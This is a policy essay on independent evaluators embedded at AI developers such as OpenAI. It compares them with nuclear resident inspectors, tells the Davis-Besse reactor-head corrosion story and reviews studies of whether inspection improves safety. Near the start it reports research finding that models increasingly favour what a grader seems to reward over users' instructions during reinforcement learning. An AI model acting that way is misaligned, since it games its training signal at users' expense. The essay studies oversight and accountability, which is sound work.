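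Evaluators also have skills that a new government office would take time to build. Apollo Research and OpenAI had worked together before the pilot. Their joint research found that models can increasingly favour whatever the grader seems to reward over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. Apollo Research therefore starts with some knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. But the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the whole field consists of only a few dozen organisations. One of them, METR, is already assessing OpenAI's training while investigating incidents at Anthropic.

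GovAI argues that evaluators who work inside a developer can examine sensitive material under the developer's own controls, so the developer can safely show them more. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides on its premises, which is much safer than sending an unreleased model to an outside laboratory. Security is one of the main reasons developers give for refusing access, and this arrangement addresses it.

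Supporters also expect the terms to improve with practice, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) included extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the contract terms were confidential. A year later, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions, and both Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms.

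Developers had also been opening up to outside evaluators before the September pledges. In early 2026 several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then published its overall assessment. METR designed the exercise, which no law required, to be repeated periodically rather than at each product launch.

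But evaluators don't always get better terms. In October METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a November footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce still can't publish results on internal-only models, much as the 2025 contracts treated the outputs of non-public models as confidential.

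That restriction is serious because internal deployment is a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will see them, but the public will learn only about models it can already use.

### What the critics object to

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She wants evaluators to interview employees because staff point out what an outsider has missed.

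Slack matters for a similar reason. If engineers complain to each other there that a monitor keeps failing, their complaints may never appear in the monitoring records OpenAI hands over. Slack already gives OpenAI the kind of written record that bank examiners make banks keep. OpenAI could presumably let assessors search the channels that concern the models they are assessing, while excluding personal messages and unrelated secrets.

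The rules on conversations are also restrictive. If an engineer on Apollo's approved list mentions that a team switched off its monitoring for a week to meet a deadline, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This is defensible, because people repeat rumours at work and a company should have a chance to correct them.

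The rule for employees who aren't on the list is harder to defend. If one of them approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with a complaint about a manager would probably stay silent. Workers at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can take a safety allegation straight to the resident inspector.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with more employees and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. This should help an evaluator who needs another expert, but it doesn't help an employee who doesn't want the company to know.

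Mowshowitz is more sympathetic. He is pleased that OpenAI chose credible groups when nobody was forcing it to choose any, but he doesn't think the agreements meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the earlier pledge, which he reads as a retreat. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilots will lead to fuller access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

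Tomek Korbak is blunter, calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. He was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and one of three safety employees the company later fired. His firing gives him reason to be critical, but he also knows better than almost anyone outside the company what those evaluators needed.

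Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, focuses on who decides what Apollo can see. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The last exception is very broad, since a developer could describe almost any detail of its training methods as intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it broke that promise. Apollo's right to say publicly what it couldn't examine is therefore one of the most important terms in the agreement.

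OpenAI correctly points out that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and says it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns with the industry. But it did have proposals to work from. GovAI had published recommendations in September, and METR a proposal in October. OpenAI chose periods of six weeks and four months rather than the continuous assessment GovAI recommended.

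Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator can refuse a bad agreement, but the developer may then invite someone less demanding. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

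### Neither residents nor designees

The assessors at OpenAI work for their own organisations, and some take no money from the company. In that respect they are more independent than FAA designees on a manufacturer's payroll. But OpenAI reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, whereas a nuclear plant doesn't approve its resident inspector. Security and conflicts of interest are sensible reasons for a check, but Congress did the reverse for aviation after the 737 MAX crashes, giving the regulator the power to approve the manufacturer's people.

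The largest difference from resident inspection is access. A resident inspector chooses what to look at each day, whereas OpenAI's assessors work from agreed lists of models, records and people. Transluce can ask for more, and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may share more to avoid embarrassment, but the arrangement doesn't give Transluce a right to the material.

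The assessors also have no regulation to enforce. Apollo's claims partly make up for this by telling them what to check, as a certification plan does for an FAA designee, but the designee's plan is based on published airworthiness rules. A developer that negotiates the claims it is assessed against could agree only to those it expects to pass. Apollo's four claims look difficult enough that this doesn't seem to have happened, but it might in a later agreement with a weaker evaluator.

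An assessor who finds something alarming can publish it, subject to redactions, or take it to the company. Transluce can raise disputes with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. No one outside the organisation has to respond to the assessor's concerns, whereas an FAA designee can at least refuse to sign.

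The pilots are also much shorter than the older forms of embedded oversight. They are closer to on-site audits, each with a fixed subject, a fixed end date and a final report. Transluce's six weeks include the end-of-year holidays. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but the two sides haven't settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could turn out to be closer to continuous oversight.

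### California's attempt to set standards

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that could make contracts with evaluators more reliable. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would employ evaluators. The other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise the state in November on whether to require developers of the most powerful systems to admit embedded evaluators, and whether to define an adequate AI audit.

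The laws mostly address evaluators' qualifications. They should make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified firm and present the result as independent scrutiny. But as Jefferson Public Radio describes them, neither law requires developers to admit evaluators or specifies what evaluators may see. Requiring admission would strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, because a developer could no longer respond to a difficult request by going without an evaluator. However, it could still look for a less demanding one on the registry.

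California also sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that it might refuse to show an evaluator, but lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, and that assessors may then struggle to win support for deeper changes. This worry is reasonable, and the paperwork errors that filled many FAA audits are an example. Bauer-Kahan worries more that developers will use voluntary tests to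 reassure the public without really looking for problems, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

The NRC's experience suggests that inspectors can have a legal right of access and still work cooperatively with a plant's owner. The resident inspectors at Browns Ferry had that right, but they got the owner to reconsider its oil leak mostly by asking a good question.

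## Why on-site inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors during the years when leaking acid was eating a hole in the lid of its reactor. The inspectors saw several signs of the leak but didn't realise what the signs meant, which challenges the argument that on-site inspectors catch what visitors miss. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes the damage as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

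### How acid ate through the reactor's lid

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. Operators dissolve boric acid in the water to help control the nuclear reaction. The top of the reactor vessel is a carbon steel cap called the vessel head. It is 18 feet across and more than six inches thick, and it weighs about 80 tons. A stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick covers its inner surface. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head, and most of them hold the control rods that slow or stop the reaction.

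The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists corrosion but can crack. When reactor water leaks through a crack, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do steel little harm. The NRC and the industry expected this to happen on vessel heads. But some of the water can stay liquid beneath the crystals, and as it evaporates, the acid becomes more concentrated and attacks carbon steel quickly. Tests had shown that steel could corrode at about four inches a year, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002. Such a leak could be too small for a plant's instruments to measure. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated that the leak that did the damage was 0.025 gallons a minute, or about 1.5 gallons an hour.

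FirstEnergy shut down the reactor in February 2002 to refuel it and check the nozzles. One nozzle tipped to one side as workers withdrew the machine they were using to repair it. They examined the surrounding steel and found a cavity about the size of a pineapple. The cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through the full thickness of the head, so only the lining was holding in the reactor's water. The NRC dates the discovery to 5 March 2002 and GAO to 7 March.

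The lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole, and emergency systems would have had to keep the fuel from melting. In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. It cautioned that it knew little about how fast the cracks and corrosion would have grown.

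### What the resident inspectors saw

The NRC sent a team, including one of the plant's resident inspectors, to Davis-Besse on 12 March 2002. The team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. GAO reconstructed what signs of it had appeared during that period and how NRC staff responded to them.

| Sign | What changed | How the NRC treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor water leaking from an unknown source | From about 0.06 gallons a minute before mid-1998 to between 0.15 and 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | Considered the repair effective, because the leak was well below the limit of 1 gallon a minute |
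| Boric acid in the air coolers | From occasional cleaning to 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 | Accepted the cleaning as routine maintenance |
| Boric acid and rust in the radiation monitors' filters | From a new filter each month to hundreds of blockages between 1998 and 2002 | Called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel" in 1999 inspection reports |
| Rust-coloured acid on the vessel head | Photographed during refuelling in 2000 | Assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head |

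These signs also had innocent explanations that were partly true. A faulty relief valve caused much of the leakage in 1998, and FirstEnergy repaired it the next year. Joints above the vessel head were also known to leak, so acid on the head could have dripped from there. Resident inspectors at Oconee and Browns Ferry succeeded because they doubted the owner's explanation. At Davis-Besse, the explanations were harder to doubt because they accounted for much of what the inspectors saw, but they didn't explain why leakage was still about three times its old level after the repair.

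A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report containing photographs of rust and boric acid on the reactor head. The inspector didn't remember seeing it but had no reason to doubt the official. He said he wouldn't have thought the photographs significant anyway, because he didn't know what the rust and boric acid might indicate. The other resident said he read all such reports and had quite possibly read that one, but would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the head before restarting the reactor.

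FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports wrongly recorded the cleaning as complete. The NRC later found that the restart schedule had limited how much acid workers could remove. Workers also had to reach the head through 18 openings, each five inches by seven, in the structure around it. FirstEnergy had put off improving this access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. In 2002, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head.

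A resident could have caught the false record by looking at the reactor vessel head, but only during a shutdown. Davis-Besse refuelled about every two years, and its 2000 shutdown lasted 42 days. Inspectors have far more work to follow during shutdowns and can't check every job. Because the residents were at the plant daily, they noticed the problems with the filters and coolers, but they could rarely get to the place where the corrosion was. Embedded evaluators at an AI developer may have a similar problem if they can read the monitoring records every day but can examine the model in training only at certain checkpoints.

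### What they had been told to look for

The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. Two plants found significant corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987, and in 1988 the NRC asked plant owners to set up programmes to control it. It also wrote a procedure for inspecting these programmes, and in 1990 it judged the one at Davis-Besse acceptable.

In 1999, boric acid corroded several bolts on a valve at Davis-Besse. The NRC cited FirstEnergy for a violation, and the company agreed to improve its programme for controlling such corrosion. NRC inspectors approved the company's completed and planned changes but never checked that it had made the planned ones. In 2000, the NRC adopted the Reactor Oversight Process and dropped its procedure for inspecting boric acid corrosion programmes, which inspectors had rarely used because other work took priority.

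The ROP also took the warning signs out of the inspection reports. Several earlier reports had mentioned the leak, the acid and the rust, but from spring 2000 inspectors could report only problems of more than minor significance, and the leak was within its limit. Every ROP rating Davis-Besse received before the corrosion was discovered was Green. The NRC had also considered FirstEnergy a good performer under its earlier system, so NRC regional managers spent little time on the plant in their performance assessment meetings.

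The regional office was also short-staffed. It was concentrating on other plants with known problems, and it had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year beginning June 1997, or from September 1999 to May 2000. As a result, the plant received fewer inspection hours than normal. Both gaps overlapped with refuelling shutdowns. The region also had vacancies for resident and regional inspectors, but GAO doubted that filling them would have been enough, because the inspectors might still not have pursued the signs of corrosion.

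Some NRC staff knew much more about the danger than the residents did. The NRC's task force found that the tests showing rapid corrosion were known inside the agency but not widely recognised. The regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's check of the vessel head in 2000 didn't know about the NRC's own bulletins and letters on boric acid, although the agency sent out only about six such documents a year on all subjects. A resident and regional officials said they had little time to read long technical reports on emerging problems. Warning signs at the plant didn't always reach regional managers either. A branch chief in the regional office told the NRC's Inspector General that he hadn't known about the coolers or the filters, and that he might have sent inspectors if someone had asked.

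The NRC also received few allegations from people at Davis-Besse, with 10 between 1997 and 2001 compared with an average of 31 at other plants. GAO warned that a low number can mean that employees don't feel free to speak. Workers who are afraid of their managers may avoid the inspector too, which weakens one of the usual arguments for having inspectors on site, that workers can report problems to them.

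### The shutdown order the NRC drafted

While the residents were seeing signs of a leak, headquarters was worried that a nozzle could break off. In spring 2001, workers at Oconee found large cracks running around several nozzles. Earlier cracks had mostly run lengthwise, which made a nozzle leak but was unlikely to break it. A crack that ran all the way around could snap the nozzle off and open a hole in the reactor.

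In August 2001, the NRC sent a bulletin asking the owners of the plants most at risk to plan nozzle inspections before 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. Owners agreed to the date for all but two reactors. The owner of one, at the D.C. Cook plant, proposed mid-January, and the NRC accepted because the reactor had recently been shut down for a month. FirstEnergy, which owned the other, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

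The NRC had good reason to think Davis-Besse was already leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles. But the NRC decided it needed direct proof of this violation before it could order a shutdown, and getting that proof required shutting the reactor down. The Union of Concerned Scientists observed that an agency with this standard would probably never order a shutdown.

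NRC staff drafted an order on the grounds that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such an order, so they borrowed the five safety principles the NRC uses to judge requests for licence changes. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five, and later decided it probably failed the fifth.

At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked if the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February. Until then, it would run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days. One official called the measures "window dressing", because a slightly cooler reactor would do little to slow the cracks in seven weeks. NRC staff thought the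 dedicated operator would make a real difference, but later learned that the operator would also have had other duties.

Some of the staff were uneasy about the compromise, but none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off before February. They were right about the nozzles, because the cracks that workers found matched the staff's predictions, but the NRC had not considered the corrosion.

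The risk estimate had the same gap. The NRC put the chance that a cracked nozzle would open a hole at 1 in 50 a year, and used FirstEnergy's estimate that such a hole would lead to core damage about 1 time in 370. Multiplying these gives an added core damage frequency of about 1 in 18,500 a year, or about 1 in 200,000 over seven weeks, which is roughly a tenth of a year.

The NRC's guidance would normally rule out licence changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk, and the estimate was over five times that. NRC officials replied that the risk lasted only seven weeks and could be averaged over the whole year. GAO's consultants compared this to excusing a driver who does 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time because the car is in the garage for the rest. The shorter period did reduce the total risk, but the seven-week figure was still ten times the limit of 1 in 2 million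 suggested in the NRC's guidance on relaxing a plant's operating requirements.

The NRC's risk calculation covered only the chance of a nozzle breaking and left out corrosion, so the true risk was higher. GAO's consultants considered the result too uncertain to be of much value. The NRC had also judged FirstEnergy's records of its 1998 and 2000 reactor head inspections too poor to count in the company's favour. But NRC staff did not review the results of those inspections themselves, although a FirstEnergy official said he had shown a resident inspector the photographs from 2000. The FAA had a similar problem with MCAS, when its test pilots had information that the engineers deciding what to delegate lacked.

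### What the investigators concluded

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that the NRC, the plant and the industry had failed to learn from earlier leaks, that FirstEnergy had neglected safety, and that the NRC had not put together what it knew about the plant. In 1993 the industry had argued that routine inspections would find leaking nozzles well before the vessel head was in danger, and the task force criticised the NRC for agreeing without independently checking whether the inspections were good enough. French regulators had taken cracked nozzles more seriously and required such extensive inspections that plant owners chose to replace their vessel heads.

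The task force largely left the delayed shutdown for the NRC's Inspector General to examine, who reported in December 2002 that the agency had acted in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. The NRC disputed this. GAO couldn't settle the matter because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision and took another year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. GAO said the process behind the decision lacked credibility, though it didn't necessarily think the decision was wrong, given what the NRC knew. An agency that wants credit for an honest judgement has to write down its reasons at the time, and so does an AI developer that overrules an embedded evaluator.

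The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, blamed the regulator more directly. Its *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2002) argued that weak oversight and enforcement had significantly undermined public trust in the agency.

The NRC's main defence was that it must rely heavily on owners for the complete and accurate information its rules require. This is fair about the cleaning, since FirstEnergy's paperwork was wrong. But it doesn't explain why the NRC failed to pursue the coolers, the filters and the rust, which its own inspectors knew about.

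The NRC also rejected two of GAO's five recommendations. GAO wanted a defined process for deciding when to shut a plant, but the NRC replied that its existing rules were sufficient and that senior managers could handle unusual cases. GAO wanted the NRC to assess safety culture directly, but the NRC thought such assessments were too subjective and feared they would lead it to manage the plants. Regulators in Brazil, Canada, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom already looked at safety culture.

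### Restart, penalties and reforms

After the discovery, a special NRC panel took over oversight of Davis-Besse, and FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without the agency's approval. The NRC eventually rated the corrosion Red, although the plant's ratings had all been Green until workers found the hole. Under the ROP, the NRC assessed the consequences of the failure well enough, but only after the failure was obvious.

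FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head and the plant's managers. The NRC also made the company assess its safety culture, which was one of the last issues to be settled. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers still thought management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety problems. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, on the condition that FirstEnergy pay for annual independent assessments of its safety culture for five years. The NRC says its later checks included reviews of 20 independent assessments. In 2009 it was satisfied that the company had dealt with the organisational problems behind the damage.

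The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. The next year, the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that some of its employees had misled the NRC. By then, the two-year shutdown had cost it about $640 million, more than a hundred times the NRC's fine. A routine refuelling cost about $60 million. The cost of the shutdown gave other owners a strong reason to look after their vessel heads, but it also gave any owner who suspected a problem a reason to delay inspecting them.

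The NRC's senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required more thorough examinations of vessel heads and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and cracked nozzles. Inspectors also had to review all of a plant's problem reports and look back five years for recurring problems. GAO expected the new work to add at least 200 inspection hours per reactor each year.

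The NRC later changed its position on safety culture. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) reports that the agency was adding it to the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), although some in the industry objected that it was too subjective. GAO welcomed the change but thought the NRC had been slow to make it. GAO also found that 97% of ROP inspection findings since 2001 had been Green, the lowest level of safety significance, so the findings might not distinguish a declining plant from others.

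In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed reducing some of this scrutiny. King recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, "based on survey data and industry performance". The rest of that procedure, which covers the reactor's pressure-holding parts, would stay much the same because those parts are so important to safety. This is reasonable if plants now control boric acid well, and even in 2004 GAO thought similar corrosion was unlikely to recur soon. But Davis-Besse's own good performance record was part of the reason nobody looked harder there.

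The new test for recording findings, which King recommended in the same paper, matters at least as much. Clogged filters and a small leak within the allowed limit would probably count as minor, because neither had disabled any safety equipment. Inspectors could still write up a recurring problem, but only if headquarters agreed. At Davis-Besse, a resident would have had to argue that the problem was important without understanding its significance.

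### Which failure mattered most

People have drawn at least four lessons from Davis-Besse, which lead to different reforms. If the inspectors were too busy, the NRC needs more of them. If they didn't understand what they saw, it needs better training. If the right specialist never heard about the filters, it needs better communication. And if the agency was reluctant to confront FirstEnergy, knowing more might have made little difference.

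The evidence for a lack of attention is mixed. The region was short-staffed, and inspectors have little spare time during a refuelling shutdown. But the senior resident said he read every problem report at the plant daily, and his colleague said he wouldn't have worried about the photographs even if he had seen them. More inspection hours would have helped only if someone had used them to check the vessel head.

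Training fits the residents' own accounts best, and it was one of the quickest changes to make. But it prepares inspectors for the kinds of accident that have already happened. A course on boric acid would have been very useful in 1999, but the NRC would have had to know that inspectors needed it. Better communication is a more general remedy, because a resident who can't interpret a sign can still report it to someone who might. NRC officials told GAO, though, that even with better communication the agency would have acted only if it considered the signs a significant safety concern.

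Reluctance to act clearly affected the NRC's decisions in the autumn of 2001, but it can't explain why the NRC missed the corrosion, because the cavity had been growing for years by then. If the NRC had issued its order, the plant would have shut down about seven weeks earlier and FirstEnergy would probably have found much the same hole. Reluctance may have mattered more in 1999, when the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's plans for its boric acid programme without checking that the company had carried them out.

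One case isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the NRC could test three of them fairly cheaply. It could take the Davis-Besse records from 1998 to 2000, remove the plant's name, and mix them with records from plants where similar signs turned out to be harmless. Some inspectors would get extra time to read them, others a short course on corrosion, and others a specialist to call. The NRC could then compare how often each group asked to see the vessel head and how often it raised false alarms. It would need inspectors who didn't already know the story, who might be hard to find because the NRC has taught it to inspectors for more than twenty years.

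To assess willingness to act, the NRC could follow a sample of concerns that residents raised and record who heard each one, what they decided and how long it took. If most of the serious concerns reached a manager who then did nothing, better training for residents would not fix the problem. An AI developer could start keeping such a record as soon as it admits an embedded evaluator.

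## What the data show about whether outside checking improves safety

Individual cases support either view of resident inspectors, who caught the clogged filters at Oconee but missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Statistics covering many plants should be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret because the NRC sends extra inspectors to plants with bad results. A simple comparison would therefore show the most trouble at the most heavily inspected plants, even if inspection improved safety.

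The number of deficiencies found, the usual measure of safety problems, is also unreliable because it depends on how much inspectors check. Since 2022 the NRC has completed two rounds of cybersecurity inspections and identified hundreds of deficiencies, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). Plants may have had many of these weaknesses before anyone checked for them.

Researchers also cannot compare inspected plants with uninspected ones, because every operating plant has had a resident inspector since 1981 and all now receive at least the baseline inspections. Several studies get around part of this problem, but none isolates the effect of having an inspector on site.

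### How much depends on who is looking

In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to try to account for violations that inspectors missed. The models related the number of violations in each inspection to the features of the plant, while allowing for inspectors overlooking violations and for violations persisting from one inspection to the next. If one inspector records far fewer violations than colleagues do at similar plants, a model like this can attribute some of the gap to the inspector.

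Feinstein used the models to study how much detection rates varied among inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants. The second question matters more, because better detection can prevent accidents only if the violations that inspectors miss are the kind that lead to accidents. Nobody can observe a missed violation, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how plants and inspectors differ. The data are also much older than the present inspection system.

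GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) raised a similar question by comparing the NRC's four regions from 2000 through 2012. In the table, lower-level findings are mostly those rated Green, while serious findings include those rated White or above and the more severe violations.

| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
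| Lower-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Lower-level findings per 1,000 hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The West recorded about 2.7 times as many lower-level findings per reactor as the Southeast. NRC officials suggested several reasons, and GAO checked the ones it had data for. Inspection hours didn't explain the gap, since the West still had 2.3 times as many findings per hour. (GAO's figure is more than 3.5 times, but it divided the hourly rate by the number of reactors, which exaggerates the difference because the hourly rate already accounts for that number.) Extra scrutiny of troubled plants didn't explain it either, because the Southeast had more reactors under increased oversight in 36 of the 48 quarters. Nor did reactor age, since the West's reactors were the youngest.

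The explanation that did fit was plant ownership. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to a company with several plants, compared with 24% in the West. NRC officials said such companies often respond to a finding at one plant by making improvements at all of them.

Some officials, including resident inspectors in the West, thought the western region pursued lower-level findings more aggressively. Regions could also record several related faults as one finding or as many. If western plants had really been almost three times worse, they should also have had many more serious findings, but the two regions had similar numbers per reactor. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two regions had only 110 serious findings between them in 13 years.

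According to King, Green findings fell to a low in 2020 because COVID-19 disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Findings that inspectors identified themselves varied much more than "self-revealing" ones, in which the fault becomes obvious, as when oil pools beside a diesel generator. This is good evidence that the number of findings depends partly on how much inspectors see, but weak evidence about safety, because neglected equipment can take years to fail and the pandemic also changed how the plants worked.

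Inspectors' length of service may also matter. In 1997 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff for data on the resident workforce, and Callan (1997) responded with *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*. These data can show how long residents stay, but not whether they notice less over time.

The seven-year limit on a resident's time at one site, described in an NRC brochure (2013), could help show whether outside checking improves safety. Because the limit moved inspectors on regardless of the plant's condition, researchers could compare a resident's last year with the successor's first. If findings jumped, the old resident might have stopped noticing problems, or the new one might have been keen to make an impression. Checking how many of the new findings concerned problems that existed before the new resident arrived would help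 to tell these explanations apart.

### Fewer sudden shutdowns after Three Mile Island

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) measured how often reactors shut down unexpectedly instead of relying on inspectors' findings. More than 70% of these unplanned outages began with a scram, a rapid emergency shutdown that puts severe stress on equipment and tests safety systems that might fail.

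They studied 47 plants that were in commercial operation before 1976, and followed 5,349 "operating spells", the stretches between one outage and the next, that began between 1976 and 1991. Simply counting outages per year would have been misleading, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a reactor that isn't running can't shut down. The risk also depends on how recently the plant refuelled and how long its last outage was. The researchers therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk of an outage at each moment while the reactor is running:

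risk at time *t* = λ₀(*t*) × exp(α + β*x*)

Here λ₀(*t*) is a baseline risk that changes with the time since start-up, and *x* describes the spell, including the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. Each plant has a separate α term for each of three periods, so comparing a plant's α terms shows how its risk changed after accounting for the other factors.

The average risk in 1980–85 was 0.80 times its level in 1976–79. By 1986–91 it was 0.51 times that level, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.56. The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and didn't rise significantly at any.

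David and colleagues said they couldn't determine definitively how much of this came from the safety reforms, but they thought the reforms may have played a major role. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and then level off, but these plants improved faster as they entered their second decade. The improvement was also concentrated at the worst plants, with risk falling significantly at 12 of the 15 riskiest but only three of the 15 safest. The NRC and the industry would have focused on the worst plants, and in the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe.

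The argument about the worst plants is weaker than it looks because it compares absolute reductions. Palisades, the riskiest plant, fell from 2.13 times the original average to 0.89 times, a 58% drop, while Point Beach 1, one of the safest, fell from 0.34 to 0.13, a 62% drop. Some of the worst plants may also have had bad luck in the 1970s and then drifted back towards the average. The researchers rejected this explanation because the safest plants didn't get worse, but a general improvement could have hidden a similar drift towards the average among those plants. Luck can't explain why the average halved, though, because they studied every large plant of that age, not only the bad ones.

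A bigger problem is that many other things changed at the same time. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry increased its training staff eightfold, and by 1988 it had 71 full-scale control-room simulators, up from 12. It also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends evaluators to plants. According to GAO, INPO had inspected each plant about every two years since 1980. INPO keeps its reports confidential and relies on peer pressure, and the industry's collective insurer uses INPO's ratings in setting some premiums. INPO could have contributed as much as the NRC to the fall in outages.

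Every operating plant had a resident inspector by 1981, but most of the improvement came after 1985. That timing fits training, maintenance and the threat of closure better than resident inspection, although the inspectors could have taken several years to have an effect. Plant owners also had a financial reason to improve. At the 27 plants where risk fell significantly, fewer lost days saved about $48 million a year in replacement power.

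Unplanned outages are also an incomplete measure of safety. The plant with the lowest risk by this measure in the late 1970s was Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the twin of the reactor that melted down. Unit 1 had the same flaw in its cooling system valve, but the flaw hadn't led to many outages.

### Plant sales and licensing delays

Researchers can learn more when a change affects some plants and not others. After states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at the sold reactors with how it changed over the same period at the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced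 the whole industry equally.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The measures included fires, serious enforcement actions and "initiating events", which are mostly emergency shutdowns. Hausman acknowledged that the estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. The improvement became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

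Together the two studies suggest that selling the plants didn't obviously harm safety and may have improved it a little. The NRC inspected both groups of plants, so the comparison tests the effect of the owners' incentives, not of inspection. Inspection may have kept profit-seeking owners from neglecting safety, but testing that would require data on plants that were sold and operated without NRC inspection.

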